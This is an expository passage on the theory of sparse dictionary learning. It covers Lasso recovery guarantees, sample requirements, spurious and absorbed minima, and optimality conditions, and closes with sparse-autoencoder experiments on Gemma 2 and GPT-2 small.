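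If the atoms span the whole space, a finer argument removes the dependence on r. An outlier's cost changes with the dictionary at a rate of at most the length of its code times the length of its residual. In a Lasso solution, no atom has an inner product larger than λ with the residual, so when the atoms span the space, the residual is of order λ. Moving the dictionary by r therefore changes an outlier's cost by order rλ. When λ is proportional to r, this change is of order r², the same as the rise in cost for ordinary samples, so r cancels.

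This second condition limits the sum of the outliers' lengths instead of the sum of their squares. The difference matters when there are many small outliers, because a hundred outliers of length 0.1 have the same total length as one of length 10 but only a hundredth of its energy. The limit also falls steeply with K. For orthonormal atoms and coefficients of ±1, the outliers' total length can be at most of order s/K^(5/2) times that of the ordinary samples. With K = 100 and s = 1, that is about one in 100,000, ignoring constants.

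The Lasso objective was not designed to resist outliers, and Gribonval and colleagues describe the robustness as a side effect of the conditions on the ordinary samples. Their theorem assumes the worst case for every outlier. Outliers in random directions would partly cancel each other's effect on the atoms, so a real data set may tolerate many more than the theorem guarantees.

### Experiments on sample size and noise

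In the 2012 paper's experiments, Jenatton and colleagues drew active coefficients uniformly with sizes between 0.1 and 10 and added Gaussian noise. They trained with SPAMS, a public implementation of online dictionary learning, updating the dictionary on batches of 512 signals and passing over the data about 25 times. They started either from D* or from a random dictionary, and chose λ on separate data so that the codes had the true number of nonzeros. To measure the error, they matched learned atoms to true ones with an assignment algorithm, which removes the effect of order and sign. They reported medians over five runs.

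The first experiment used an overcomplete dictionary that joins the identity matrix to a Hadamard matrix, an orthogonal matrix whose entries all have the same absolute value. At low noise, the error fell as N grew, at about the predicted rate. The second experiment used a Hadamard basis and 75,000 signals, and the error grew with the noise level, again at about the predicted rate.

The predictions for d and K matched the experiments less well. Dividing the errors by the predicted factors, √(dK³) in the first experiment and √d in the second, should have made the curves for different dictionary sizes coincide, but it did not. Jenatton and colleagues concluded that their bounds are too pessimistic. They had also expected coherence to make the error in the first experiment level off at large N, but they saw a much milder effect. The revised theorem, which has no such error floor in the noiseless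 case, fits this better.

Random starts led to about the same errors as starts at D*. This is encouraging for practice, but the data followed the assumed model closely, and λ was set using the true sparsity, which is unknown for real data.

### Sample requirements compared

Gribonval and colleagues compare their sample requirement with those of other papers, some of which study algorithms rather than minima. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012) gave an algorithm that provably recovers a basis. Arora, Ge and Moitra (2013) recovered overcomplete dictionaries by clustering samples that share an atom. Agarwal and colleagues (2013) also used clustering, in one method for coefficients of ±1 and in another that follows it with alternating l1 minimization. Schnass (2014) studied local optima of two objectives without an l1 penalty. One is the objective of the K-SVD algorithm, which limits the number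 of nonzeros directly.

The last column of the table gives the value of each formula with its constant set to 1, for K = 100, s = 5 and r = 0.01, with d = 100 for bases and d = 50 otherwise. These values are meant for comparing growth rates and don't indicate how many samples to collect.

| Result | Setting | What it establishes | Samples, to order | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gribonval and Schnass | Basis, no noise | D* is a local minimum of the l1 criterion | K log K / (p(1 − p)) | 9,700 |
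| Wu and Yu | Basis, no noise | Same, with the exact boundary | K log K / p | 9,200 |
| Geng and colleagues | Overcomplete, no noise | True dictionary and codes are a local minimum | K³s | 5 million |
| Jenatton and colleagues | Overcomplete, noise | Lasso minimum near D* | dK³, up to logarithms and other factors | 50 million |
| Gribonval and colleagues | Overcomplete, noise, outliers | Lasso minimum within r of D* | dK³ without noise | 50 million |
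| Schnass, K-SVD objective | Overcomplete tight frames, noise | Local minimum near D* | dK³ | 50 million |
| Schnass, response maximization | Overcomplete, noise | Local maximum within r of D* | dK³s / r² | 2.5 trillion |
| Spielman and colleagues | Basis, no noise | Algorithm returns D* | K² log² K | 210,000 |
| Arora and colleagues | Overcomplete, noise | Algorithm gets within r | K² log K / s² + K log K (s² + log(1/r)) | 15,000 |
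| Agarwal and colleagues, alternating | Overcomplete, no noise | Algorithm returns D* | K² log K | 46,000 |
| Agarwal and colleagues, ±1 coefficients | Overcomplete, no noise | Algorithm returns D* | K log(dK) | 850 |

In theory, the algorithms need fewer samples than the local-minimum results for overcomplete dictionaries, although they guarantee more. But they require sparser coefficients. Agarwal and colleagues allow s only up to the order of 1/√μ and small powers of d and K, while the Lasso theorem's overlap condition, taken alone, allows s up to 1/(4μ). Gribonval and colleagues noted that these algorithms had not yet been tested on practical problems.

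The Lasso result's requirement of dK³ samples is probably higher than necessary. Gribonval and colleagues suggest that sharper concentration bounds could reduce it to dK², and they cite a lower bound by Jung, Eldar and Görtz (2014) that implies that at least K² samples are needed. That bound cannot apply to every setting, since Agarwal and colleagues need only about K log(dK) samples for noiseless data with coefficients of ±1.

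The later papers by Wu and Yu and by Wang and colleagues sharpened the conditions for bases with exact reproduction, but not for the Lasso. The main limitation for the Lasso is the requirement that every sample keep its true signs, which restricts the analysis to a neighbourhood of size proportional to λ. The lower bound on φ, by contrast, holds up to r = 0.15 and needs only that small sets of atoms be nearly orthogonal. If one could show that the Lasso cost stays close to φ on average, even if not on every sample, the minimum near D* would be the lowest point in a region whose size doesn't shrink with λ. That region could not extend much beyond a constant distance from D*, because swapping two atoms with inner product μ gives a dictionary of equal cost at distance 2√(1 − μ). Gribonval and colleagues expect that such an argument, which would tolerate wrong signs on a few samples, could also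 replace the worst-case quantities α_min, M_α and M_ε with averages. They propose convex duality as a way to extend the result to dictionaries with more than about d² atoms.

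## Is the true dictionary the only minimum, or the best one?

Keeping the cheapest result of several random starts, the usual practice, finds D* only if D* is the global minimum.

When each sample uses only one atom, the true dictionary D* is the global minimum of the l1 criterion, unique up to the order and signs of its atoms. If x = Σ α_k d_k and all atoms have length one, the triangle inequality gives ‖x‖ ≤ Σ|α_k|, with equality only if every active atom lies on the line through x. The criterion is therefore at least the total length of the data vectors. D* reaches this bound when each sample uses one atom, however many atoms it has and however similar they are. Another dictionary with K atoms can reach it only by having an atom on each of the same K lines. When samples use two or more atoms, the criterion at D* is above the bound, and another dictionary can have a lower value.

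### A basis that costs less than the true one

Wang and colleagues give an example in the plane. The true atoms are the two coordinate axes, and each is active independently with probability 0.67. The amplitudes are Gaussian with a standard deviation of about 10, and their correlation is either 0.98 or −0.98 with equal probability. When both atoms are active, the data point falls close to one of the two diagonals, with a standard deviation of 14.1 along it and only 1.4 across it.

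Wang and colleagues draw 2,000 samples and plot the l1 cost for every pair of atom directions. The true basis is a sharp local minimum but not the global one. Comparing its expected l1 norm with that of the basis whose atoms point along the diagonals shows why.

| Active atoms | Share of samples | True basis | Diagonal basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 45% | 16.04 | 12.41 |
| One | 44% | 8.02 | 11.34 |
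| None | 11% | 0 | 0 |
| All samples | 100% | 10.75 | 10.59 |

A point near a diagonal needs one large and one small coefficient in the diagonal basis but two large ones in the true basis, so its l1 norm is smaller in the diagonal basis. A point on an axis needs two equal coefficients in the diagonal basis, which raises its l1 norm by a factor of √2. With an activation probability of 0.67, the average l1 norm is 1.5 percent lower in the diagonal basis. This difference is small enough that the true basis would have the lower average in about one in twenty batches of 2,000 samples.

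The local theory does not show that another basis has a lower expected objective. The atoms are orthogonal and the two signs of the correlation cancel, so the matrix B in the sharpness condition is exactly zero, and D* passes the local test with the largest possible margin. Rotating both atoms together raises the expected objective from 10.75 to about 11.33 at 19 degrees, then lowers it to 10.59 at 45 degrees, where the atoms form the diagonal basis. A descent method restricted to orthogonal bases that starts at a random angle would end at the diagonal basis about 58 percent of the time. Running it several times and keeping the result with the lowest objective would usually select the wrong basis.

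The example depends on fairly dense coefficients. The diagonal basis gives a lower average l1 norm than the true basis only if the activation probability is above about 0.65. The threshold would still be 0.59 if the amplitudes lined up perfectly with the diagonals. The true basis uses fewer nonzero coefficients, though, averaging 1.34 per sample compared with 1.78 for the diagonal basis.

### Why only one minimum can be sharp

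The diagonal basis has a lower objective value than D*, but it is a smooth minimum of the population objective, while D* sits at a kink. The minimum is smooth because the diagonal basis's coefficients are exactly zero only when both true atoms are off. More generally, Wang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 8 that if D* is a sharp local minimum of the population objective, then no other basis is one, apart from copies of D*. If D* is not sharp, the objective has no sharp local minimum.

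The theorem makes two assumptions about the coefficients:

- **Enough variation among the zeros.** Every atom is sometimes off, and in the samples where it is off, no fixed combination of the other coefficients is always zero.
- **No exact cancellation.** A fixed combination of the coefficients is zero only if every term in it is zero, except with probability zero.

All the coefficient models covered by the sharpness condition satisfy both, and so does the counterexample.

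Uniqueness follows from counting zeros. Let β be the coefficients of the data in some other basis D. Each β_k is a fixed combination of the true coefficients, and unless D is a copy of D*, some β_k combines at least two of them. Since exact cancellation is excluded, this β_k is zero only when every true coefficient in its combination is zero, which leaves at most K − 2 true coefficients that can be nonzero. In those samples, the other K − 1 coefficients β_j are fixed combinations of these at most K − 2 true coefficients, so there are weights z_j, not all zero, for which Σ_{j≠k} z_j β_j is zero in all of those samples.

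Now mix an amount t z_j of atom k into each other atom j. The change in the objective proportional to |t| comes only from samples with β_k = 0, and it vanishes. The remaining first-order change is proportional to t, so for at least one sign of t the objective does not increase to first order. D therefore cannot be a sharp minimum.

If the amplitudes have no density, uniqueness can fail. Wang and colleagues point out that coefficients of ±1 violate the second assumption, because two active coefficients cancel with probability 1/2. Suppose the true atoms are again the two axes, active independently with probability p, but with amplitudes of ±1. Whenever both are active, the point lies on a diagonal, so one of its coefficients in the diagonal basis is zero. The two-atom condition then holds for the diagonal basis too, so that basis is a sharp local minimum for every p above zero. Its l1 objective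 is √2·p(2 − p), compared with 2p for the true basis, so the true basis has the lower objective when p is below 0.59. Even then, an algorithm can get stuck at the diagonal basis.

For N samples, Theorem 9 gives a weaker result. It also assumes that the coefficients are bounded, which excludes Gaussian ones, and that N grows faster than K log K. For any fixed sharpness ε and any fixed bound on how much D⁻¹ can stretch a vector, the probability goes to zero that some basis within the bound, other than a copy of D*, is a local minimum with sharpness at least ε.

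The threshold ε is needed because finite samples create small kinks everywhere in the cost. If a basis has an atom that passes exactly through a data point, a coefficient of that point is zero, and turning the atom either way raises the l1 norm of the point's coefficients in proportion to the angle. This adds a slope of order 1/N to the average cost, so a spurious minimum can be slightly sharp in the sample. The bound on D⁻¹ excludes bases whose atoms are nearly linearly dependent. The theorem doesn't establish that D* itself is a sharp minimum in the sample.

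Neither theorem rules out smooth spurious minima, and the counterexample has one with a lower objective value than D*. A descent algorithm could converge to such a minimum, although checking for sharpness afterwards could show that it is spurious. Both theorems also require the dictionary to be a basis and the data to be noiseless. Noise removes the exact zeros, so even D* is no longer sharp in the population objective. For overcomplete dictionaries, the counting argument fails because a sample no longer has a unique code. Wang and colleagues leave both cases to future work.

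### One atom too many

The theorems also assume that the learned dictionary has exactly as many atoms as the true one, and even one extra atom changes the result. In practice the true number is unknown, and people often train with more atoms than they expect to need.

If d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal unit-norm atoms in the true dictionary, the sample x = d₁ + d₂ has a code with an l1 norm of 2. Adding a third unit-norm atom in the direction of d₁ + d₂ lets a single coefficient of √2 ≈ 1.41 represent x, which is the lowest l1 norm any dictionary of unit-norm atoms can achieve for this sample.

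The third atom lowers the l1 norm well before it reaches the diagonal. If it lies at an angle t from d₁ towards d₂, the code for d₁ + d₂ with the smallest l1 norm uses the third atom and d₂, with coefficients 1/cos t and 1 − tan t. At 10 degrees these are 1.015 and 0.824, so the l1 norm is 1.84. For small t the norm is about 2 − t, so it falls at first order in t.

Suppose a dictionary contains d₁ twice. Tilting the duplicate towards d₂ by a small angle t saves about t|α₁| in every sample in which α₁ and α₂ have the same sign. All other samples can keep using the original d₁, so they lose nothing. With orthogonal atoms and Bernoulli-Gaussian coefficients with p = 0.1, the expected l1 norm falls by about 0.004t. Without the duplicate, tilting d₁ raises the expected l1 norm by about 0.072t, because samples that contain d₁ but not d₂ then need a small coefficient on d₂ as well. The savings in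 same-sign samples don't offset this increase, because equal losses in opposite-sign samples cancel them.

If two atoms are ever active together, a dictionary that contains D* and a duplicate is not a local minimum, however sparse the coefficients are. This also holds for the Lasso objective. For orthonormal atoms, shrinkage leaves a residual of size λ along each active atom. If d₁ and d₂ are active together, a duplicate of d₁ that tilts towards d₂ can fit part of this residual.

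A spare atom that points in an arbitrary direction, by contrast, stays unused. With 100 orthonormal true atoms and five active per sample, a random direction has small components along nearly all of the true atoms. A sample that used the spare atom would have to cancel its components along the sample's inactive atoms, which would raise the l1 objective overall. Small rotations of the spare atom do not change this, so the true atoms can remain in place. Whether a spare atom does harm therefore depends on where it starts.

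Adding an atom can never raise the lowest achievable cost, because the codes can give it zero weight. The l1 cost therefore cannot be used to determine the true number of atoms. When samples combine several atoms, the lowest cost generally keeps falling as atoms are added beyond the true number.

### One atom for every ray of data

The decline stops when the cost reaches the floor. With one atom pointing at each of the N data points, every sample needs a single coefficient equal to its own length. Data points that lie on the same ray from the origin can share an atom, so the number of atoms needed is the number of distinct rays. (If coefficients can be negative, opposite rays can share one as well.)

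These atoms may be quite different from the true ones. Suppose 100 orthogonal atoms generate the data, and exactly two are active in every sample, both at amplitude 1. The samples then lie on 4,950 rays, one for each possible pair, so the wide dictionary with the lowest l1 penalty has 4,950 atoms, none of which is a true atom. If the amplitudes vary continuously, practically every sample lies on its own ray.

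Bach, Mairal and Ponce (2008), in *Convex Sparse Matrix Factorizations*, derived this limit for the penalized problem. They treat the matrix of reconstructions DA, where A contains the codes, as the unknown. The penalty on a given reconstruction is the smallest total l1 norm of any codes and unit-length atoms that produce it. If the number of atoms is unlimited, this penalty is a norm, and with an l1 penalty on the codes it equals the sum of the lengths of the reconstructed points. The whole problem is then convex. In the notation of the Lasso objective, its solution is

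x̂ᵢ = max(‖xᵢ‖ − λ, 0) · xᵢ/‖xᵢ‖

Each data point moves a distance λ towards the origin, and points within λ of the origin become zero. The dictionary is a rescaled copy of the remaining data points.

Bach and colleagues called this solution, in which each sample has its own atom, trivial and concluded that an l1 penalty alone does not produce small dictionaries. They added the l2 norm of each atom's coefficients across all samples to the penalty. If n samples use an atom with coefficient 1, the l1 norm is n but the l2 norm is only √n, so the added term is smaller when samples share an atom than when each has its own. In their simulations, the convex method did better in some settings, but the ordinary non-convex method did better when the codes were very sparse and the dictionary was small.

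Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, reaches a similar limit for non-negative codes. The first step replaces the unit-length constraint on atoms by a penalty on their squared length, which leaves the solutions unchanged up to scaling. For fixed codes, the best dictionary then has a closed formula. After substituting it, and leaving out the bias (a constant vector added to every reconstruction), one has to minimize

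Tr[(λI + Q)⁻¹XᵀX] + 1ᵀQ1

where Q = AᵀA holds the inner products between the codes of every pair of samples, and 1ᵀQ1 is the sum of its entries. This function is convex in Q.

The limit on the number of atoms is the only remaining source of non-convexity. If two matrices Q₁ and Q₂ each come from codes with K atoms, their average may require up to 2K. Dorrell notes that N(N + 1)/2 atoms are enough to represent any admissible Q, so the limit no longer matters with that many. For 2,000 samples this is about 2 million atoms, and even checking whether Q is admissible is NP-hard, so the result is useful for theory but not for computation.

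Convexity is possible here because reordering the atoms or flipping their signs changes neither Q nor DA. All these copies of a dictionary become one point, so averaging them no longer produces a zero matrix. However, Bach and colleagues warn that the original problem of minimizing over the atoms and codes may still lead to several local minima, even with a very large dictionary.

With a bias b, the relevant rays start at b instead of the origin. As λ goes to zero, the best b is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the data. Points within λ of b need no atom. When Dorrell trained a 30-atom dictionary on data that form a cross in the plane, only four atoms became active, one for each arm. One-dimensional data need at most two atoms, which point in opposite directions. Dorrell also uses the limit to explain feature splitting, in which wider autoencoders replace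 one concept with several narrower ones. However, the analysis optimizes each sample's code separately, so a single-pass encoder may not reach the same solutions.

### When would another atom help?

For any given dictionary, a simple test decides whether it has reached this limit. Compute the Lasso code of every sample and the residual Rᵢ = xᵢ − Dαᵢ. If

maxᵢ ‖Rᵢ‖ ≤ λ

then no additional atom can lower the cost. Dorrell derives the test by letting an unused atom, which has length zero after the unit-length constraint is removed, grow in an arbitrary direction.

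One can also prove it directly for data without a bias. At the optimal code, the Lasso cost of a sample equals ⟨x, R⟩ − ½‖R‖². For any dictionary D′ whose atoms all have an inner product of at most λ in absolute value with R, the cost is at least this large. The reason is that for every code α,

½‖x − D′α‖² ≥ ⟨x − D′α, R⟩ − ½‖R‖² and λ‖α‖₁ ≥ ⟨D′α, R⟩

and adding the two inequalities gives the bound. If ‖R‖ ≤ λ, every unit vector meets the requirement, so no dictionary of any size can have a lower cost. If ‖R‖ > λ for some sample, a new atom in the direction of R has an inner product larger than λ with the residual. The Lasso will use it, and the cost falls.

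The true dictionary almost always fails this test. In a Lasso solution, the inner product between the residual and each active atom is exactly λ in absolute value. The residual therefore has length at least λ, with equality only if it is parallel to every active atom, so it is longer than λ whenever two active atoms lie on different lines. For orthonormal atoms with s active coefficients larger than λ, its length is λ√s.

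In the example x = d₁ + d₂ with λ = 0.1, the residual has length 0.141 and the cost with the true atoms is 0.190. Adding a third atom in the direction of d₁ + d₂ lowers the cost to 0.136. Adding an atom to the true dictionary fails to lower the cost only when every sample uses at most one atom.

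## What happens when features co-occur or form a hierarchy?

Most of the coefficient models so far assume that each atom activates independently of the others. Real data probably violate this assumption more often than any other. For example, every labrador is a dog, so a feature for labradors never appears without the feature for dogs. The blog post *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* argues that co-occurrence is the norm, because any true statement of the form "X is Y" links two concepts that appear together.

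### A child that appears only with its parent

A simple example has two orthogonal unit atoms, a parent d₂ ("dog") and a child d₁ ("labrador"). The parent is active in 20 percent of samples, and the child is active in 5 percent, only when the parent is. Every active coefficient is 1, so 15 percent of samples equal d₂, 5 percent equal d₁ + d₂ and the rest are zero. With the true atoms, the average l1 norm of the coefficients is 0.20 + 0.05 = 0.25.

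The same data can be written with a child atom that contains a little of the parent:

x = α₁(d₁ + εd₂) + (α₂ − εα₁)d₂

Bringing the new child atom back to unit length multiplies its coefficient by √(1 + ε²). The average l1 norm becomes

0.15 + 0.05 · (√(1 + ε²) + 1 − ε)

For small ε, the square root adds only about ε²/2, so the cost is about 0.25 − 0.05ε. This decreases linearly in ε, so the true dictionary is not a local minimum. The cost keeps falling until ε = 1, where it is 0.15 + 0.05√2 ≈ 0.221.

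At ε = 1 the child atom points along d₁ + d₂, and the parent's coefficient is zero in every sample that contains the child, which is called feature absorption. Each nonzero sample uses a single atom, so the objective reaches its lower bound, the average length of the data vectors. The absorbed dictionary is therefore the global minimum, and more data or more random starts only make it easier to find.

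The two-atom condition for a basis explains the failure. Samples with the child on and the parent off normally keep the child atom from tilting, because a tilted child atom needs an extra parent coefficient to correct it in those samples. A strict hierarchy has no such samples. The parent atom does not tilt, because turning it towards the child by t lowers the loss by 0.05t but raises it by 0.15t in the samples where the parent is on alone. As a result, the child atom is on in the right samples but points in the wrong direction. The parent atom keeps its correct direction but is off in samples where it should be on.

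If the coefficients had random signs, the reductions in the l1 norm would cancel, and orthogonal atoms would remain a minimum, though not a sharp one. Any overlap between the atoms, however small, would still destroy that minimum. A strict hierarchy also violates the assumption behind the uniqueness theorem of Wang and colleagues, that the other coefficients vary freely enough while any one atom is off.

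The absorbed dictionary also has a lower Lasso objective than the true one. For a sample d₁ + d₂, the objective is 2λ − λ² with the true atoms and √2λ − λ²/2 with the absorbed atom, which is lower for every λ below 1. The absorbed dictionary also has fewer active atoms per sample, 0.20 against 0.25.

### Absorption in small autoencoders

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named the phenomenon in *A is for Absorption*, after studying sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. One latent (an entry of the autoencoder's code) seemed to detect words that start with S, but stayed off for "short". Another latent, specific to the word "short", supplied the "starts with S" direction instead.

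An autoencoder can absorb a feature only if its encoder can produce the required code in one pass, and Chanin and colleagues show that it can. In our notation, the encoder computes the parent's coefficient as the dot product of the input with d₂ − εd₁, which gives 1 on a parent-only sample and 1 − ε on a sample with both features. The reconstruction is perfect for every ε from 0 to 1, and the l1 norm falls steadily as ε increases. Their proof lets the child atom grow to length √2, so the l1 penalty at full absorption would be 0.20 in our example instead of 0.221, but its slope at ε = 0 is the same.

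The proof follows one path along which the loss falls, so it shows that training can move away from the true features but not where it ends up. An experiment on that question used four orthogonal features in 50 dimensions and an l1-trained autoencoder with four latents. One feature, the parent, was active in 25 percent of samples, and the other three in 5 percent each. When all four were independent, the autoencoder recovered them. When one of the three could fire only with the parent, its decoder atom became a mixture of its own direction and the parent's, while the remaining two features were unaffected. In the blog post's version of the run, a sample containing both the parent and the dependent feature activated a single latent at 1.42, almost exactly the length of d₁ + d₂.

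If the parent's amplitude varies, one atom can no longer fit all the joint samples. When the amplitude has mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, the l1 criterion is lowest at ε ≈ 0.9, so the parent keeps a small coefficient to correct for the variation. The trained autoencoder behaved similarly: when both features had amplitude 1, the parent latent fired at 0.20 instead of 1, and it stopped firing when the parent's amplitude dropped to 0.75. Someone who inspects only strong activations would miss these cases.

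### A child that sometimes appears alone

*Feature Hedging* (2025) describes absorption as requiring a hierarchy, in which the child never appears without the parent. But a weaker form of co-occurrence is enough to move the minimum. Let h be the share of the child's samples in which the parent is also on. For coefficients of size 1, the two-atom condition for the child atom is

2h − 1 < μ < 1

where μ is the inner product of the two atoms. Orthogonal atoms fail as soon as the parent accompanies the child more than half the time. At h = 0.95 the atoms would need an inner product above 0.9.

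That condition allows negative coefficients, which sparse autoencoders usually don't. In a sample with only the child, a tilted child atom adds some of d₂ to the reconstruction, and only a negative parent coefficient could remove it. Without one, the error remains and adds half its square to the Lasso objective. The balance found earlier for co-occurring atoms then gives a tilt of about λh/(1 − h) radians, or 19λ at h = 0.95. Minimizing the exact objective with the parent atom held fixed gives about 5 degrees for λ = 0.005 and 18 degrees for λ = 0.02. Above λ ≈ 0.043, the parent coefficient is zero in every sample that contains both features, and absorption is practically complete.

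*Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* tested this 95 percent case with two l1 coefficients. At 0.005 the parent latent still fired at 0.61 on joint samples. At 0.02 it was silent there, and the child latent fired at 1.40 on joint samples and 0.70 when the child appeared alone. An activation of 0.70 on an atom halfway between the two features adds about half a unit of "dog" to a sample that contains none. (The penalties are not directly comparable with λ, since the loss may be scaled differently and the encoder is not an exact Lasso solver.)

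The same post found that absorption disappeared when the encoder and decoder shared their weights. The parent's encoder direction then cannot contain −d₁ unless its decoder atom does too. Sharing weights stops the autoencoder from reaching the minimum of the Lasso objective but does not move that minimum. The follow-up post *Broken Latents* reports that the fix fails in toy settings with fewer latents than true features, and that autoencoders with shared weights trained on Gemma 2 2B still seemed to show absorption or something like it.

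### A condition that assumes no model of the data

All these calculations start from known features. Dorrell starts from the learned solution and asks what the codes of any local minimum must look like, whatever generated the data. His objective is, up to a factor of two, the average over samples of

½‖x − Dα − b‖² + λ‖α‖₁, with α ≥ 0 and unit-length atoms

This is the Lasso objective with non-negative codes and a bias b. The codes are free variables for each sample, with no encoder.

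We can derive the condition by attempting an absorption. Let m_j be the average of α_j over all samples. Suppose we subtract τα_j from α_k in every sample, for some small τ > 0, and replace atom d_j by d_j + τd_k. This leaves the reconstruction unchanged and lowers atom k's average coefficient by τm_j. Atom j becomes longer by τ⟨d_j, d_k⟩, and restoring its length raises its average coefficient by τm_j⟨d_j, d_k⟩. The sum of the average coefficients therefore falls by τm_j(1 − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩).

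However, α_k would become negative in samples where k is off and j is on. To prevent that, add a constant to α_k in all samples, as large as the worst case requires, and let the bias cancel its effect on the reconstruction. The constant is τ times the largest α_j seen while k is off. The attempt fails to lower the cost if this constant is at least as large as the saving:

largest α_j/m_j while k is off ≥ 1 − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩

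The opposite move, which adds τα_j to α_k, similarly requires the smallest α_j/m_j among samples where k is off to be at most 1 − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩. When moves can combine any of the atoms, this interval becomes a convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of a collection of points. In Dorrell's formulation, for every atom k, the vector of negative cosines −⟨d_j, d_k⟩, with one entry for each atom j, must lie in the convex hull of the normalized codes α_j/m_j − 1 from the samples where k is off. The penalty weight λ drops out because every move leaves the reconstruction unchanged.

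Gribonval and Schnass had the corresponding condition for a basis with exact reconstruction and codes of either sign. To compare the two, suppose the codes happen to be non-negative. Both conditions then ask for weights v_i on the samples where k is off such that, for every other atom j,

Σ v_i α_j (samples with k off) = (1 − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩) Σ α_j (all samples)

The 2010 condition restricts each weight to between 0 and 2, while Dorrell's allows any non-negative weights that add up to N. The upper limit of 2 disappears because Dorrell's setting forbids negative codes instead of penalizing them, and the bias fixes the total.

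With orthogonal atoms and equal amplitudes, the older condition holds for a near-hierarchy only if the parent is off in at least half of the samples where the child is on. Under the newer condition, a single such sample can be enough to satisfy the pairwise test.

### What it permits and forbids

"Labrador" is always off when its parent "dog" is off, so its normalized code is −1 at every point of the hull. The condition then requires a cosine of exactly 1, so the two atoms must be identical. A strict hierarchy therefore cannot appear as two separate atoms in any local minimum, whatever the angle between them or the value of λ. Feature splitting and absorption both avoid this by making the atoms mutually exclusive. Splitting replaces "dog" with one atom per breed, and absorption turns "dog" into "any dog without an atom of its own".

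If features' ranges don't depend on each other, every combination of extreme values of the other features still occurs while atom k is off, so the hull is large enough to satisfy the condition at any angle between the atoms. Strongly correlated features can also satisfy it if a few samples with one feature on and the other off extend the hull far enough. Two features that are never off together violate it if their atoms are too closely aligned, because mixing part of one atom into the other then lowers the l1 penalty.

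Mutually exclusive categories have an exact rule. Let q_j be the probability of category j, and suppose that some samples belong to no category. One atom per category satisfies the condition exactly when, for every k,

Σ_{j≠k} q_j (1 − ⟨d_j, d_k⟩) ≤ 1

Orthogonal atoms always satisfy the condition, since the sum is then at most the probability that some other category is on. Atoms that point in opposite directions contribute twice as much to the sum, so the condition holds for every geometry only if, for every k, the categories other than k together cover at most half of the samples. If each sample belongs to some category, atoms with non-negative inner products fail. For example, with two equally common orthogonal categories, setting the bias to one of them and using a single atom for the difference lowers the loss.

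Dorrell checked the pairwise case by training two-atom dictionaries on toy data at different angles. The learned codes mixed the two sources noticeably only where the condition predicted mixing.

### What may stay in the residual

The same kind of argument also limits what structure a dictionary can leave unexplained. At an optimum, the residual's inner product with atom d_k equals λ in samples where k is on and is at most λ where k is off. This inner product averages to zero over all samples because the bias removes any constant part.

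Suppose the residuals vary along a principal direction u, and let s be the strength of this variation in each sample, with mean zero and variance σ². Dorrell shows that −⟨d_k, u⟩ must then lie between the smallest and largest values of λs/σ² over the samples where feature k is off. A larger λ allows more structure to remain in the residuals.

For example, suppose the missing feature has amplitude 1 and is on in 5 percent of samples, independently of atom k, and λ = 0.1. Then s is −0.05 or 0.95 and σ² = 0.0475, so the condition holds as long as ⟨d_k, u⟩ is at most about 0.105. An orthogonal feature can therefore stay in the residual without disturbing atom k. If the missing feature appears only when atom k is on, s is constant over the samples where k is off, and the interval shrinks to a point. An atom orthogonal to the missing feature then violates the condition, so a dictionary with a "dog"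 atom but no "labrador" atom must mix some of the labrador direction into "dog".

A softer dependence can also cause a failure, but only in one direction. If a missing feature is weak whenever atom k is off and strong only when k is on, the upper end of the interval is low, so an atom that points away from the missing feature fails the condition. These conditions apply only to atoms already in use.

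### A dense variable becomes two atoms

Dorrell reports that in 2025 Xiaoqing Sun and co-authors found latents in Gemma 2 autoencoders that fire on 10 to 50 percent of inputs and come in pairs with opposite decoder directions. The pairs disappeared when the autoencoder could use negative codes.

He explains them with data that vary along a single line, for which two opposite atoms are always enough. Even a distant cluster of points doesn't benefit from its own atom, because it lies in the same direction as the nearer points.

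When the data lie on a line and λ is small, the best bias is the ordinary median. If the variable equals its minimum in more than half of the samples, the median is that minimum, and one atom covers everything above it. If a continuous variable exceeds its minimum in more than half of the samples, the median lies inside its range, and the data on each side need their own atom.

Suppose the variable is zero in 40 percent of samples and uniform between 0 and 1 in the rest. The average code is 0.300 with one atom and the bias at zero, but 0.283 with two opposite atoms and the bias at the median, 1/6. Each atom covers one side of the median, so neither can fire in more than half of the samples, which agrees with the 50 percent ceiling in Gemma 2. The threshold shifts somewhat for larger λ. The learned dictionary replaces the variable's single direction and natural zero with two directions and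 a different zero.

This result also applies to ordinary autoencoders, since a single-pass encoder can compute these codes exactly. In Dorrell's simulation with ten atoms, only two became active, and their codes matched the formula.

### Tests on GPT-2 small

Dorrell tested the conditions on a public l1-trained autoencoder with 24,576 latents. It was trained on activations from layer 8 of the language model GPT-2 small on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. He took the latents that were active on more than 0.5 percent of 65,024 tokens from that text, about 3,700 latents, and checked the pairwise condition for all 14 million ordered pairs. None violated it. Lowering the cutoff to 0.2 percent gave 8,800 latents and 77 million pairs, again with no violations.

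The pairwise test is easy to pass. As Dorrell points out, a single token with the child on and the parent off can be enough. Unrelated latents would practically always pass, because to fail, hundreds of activations of one would all have to coincide by chance with activations of the other. The result shows that no tested latent is strictly nested in another, as the theory predicts. It doesn't show that the latents match the model's own features, and a dictionary with heavy absorption would also pass.

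To show that violations are possible, he applied the same autoencoder to other layers and other text.

| Data | Pairwise violations |
|---|---|
| Layer 8, OpenWebText | 0 |
| Layers 7 and 9 | 0 each |
| Layer 6 | 22 |
| Layer 4 | 146 |
| Layer 10 | 3 |
| C4, English Wikipedia, the Pile | 0 |
| German and French Wikipedia, code | Some in each |

The number of violations grows towards earlier layers but hardly at all towards layer 10, even though the autoencoder's reconstruction is worst there. All the violations he examined were strict hierarchies, but few looked like hierarchies of concepts. At layer 6, 18 of the 22 shared one parent, a latent that fires on all of the first 40 tokens of a text at that layer but on only 6 to 38 percent of them at layer 8. It is therefore a parent of any layer 6 latent that fires only on those early tokens. In French text, a latent for foreign words in English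 prose fires so widely that it becomes a parent of latents for ordinary grammar, which almost always fire without it on OpenWebText.

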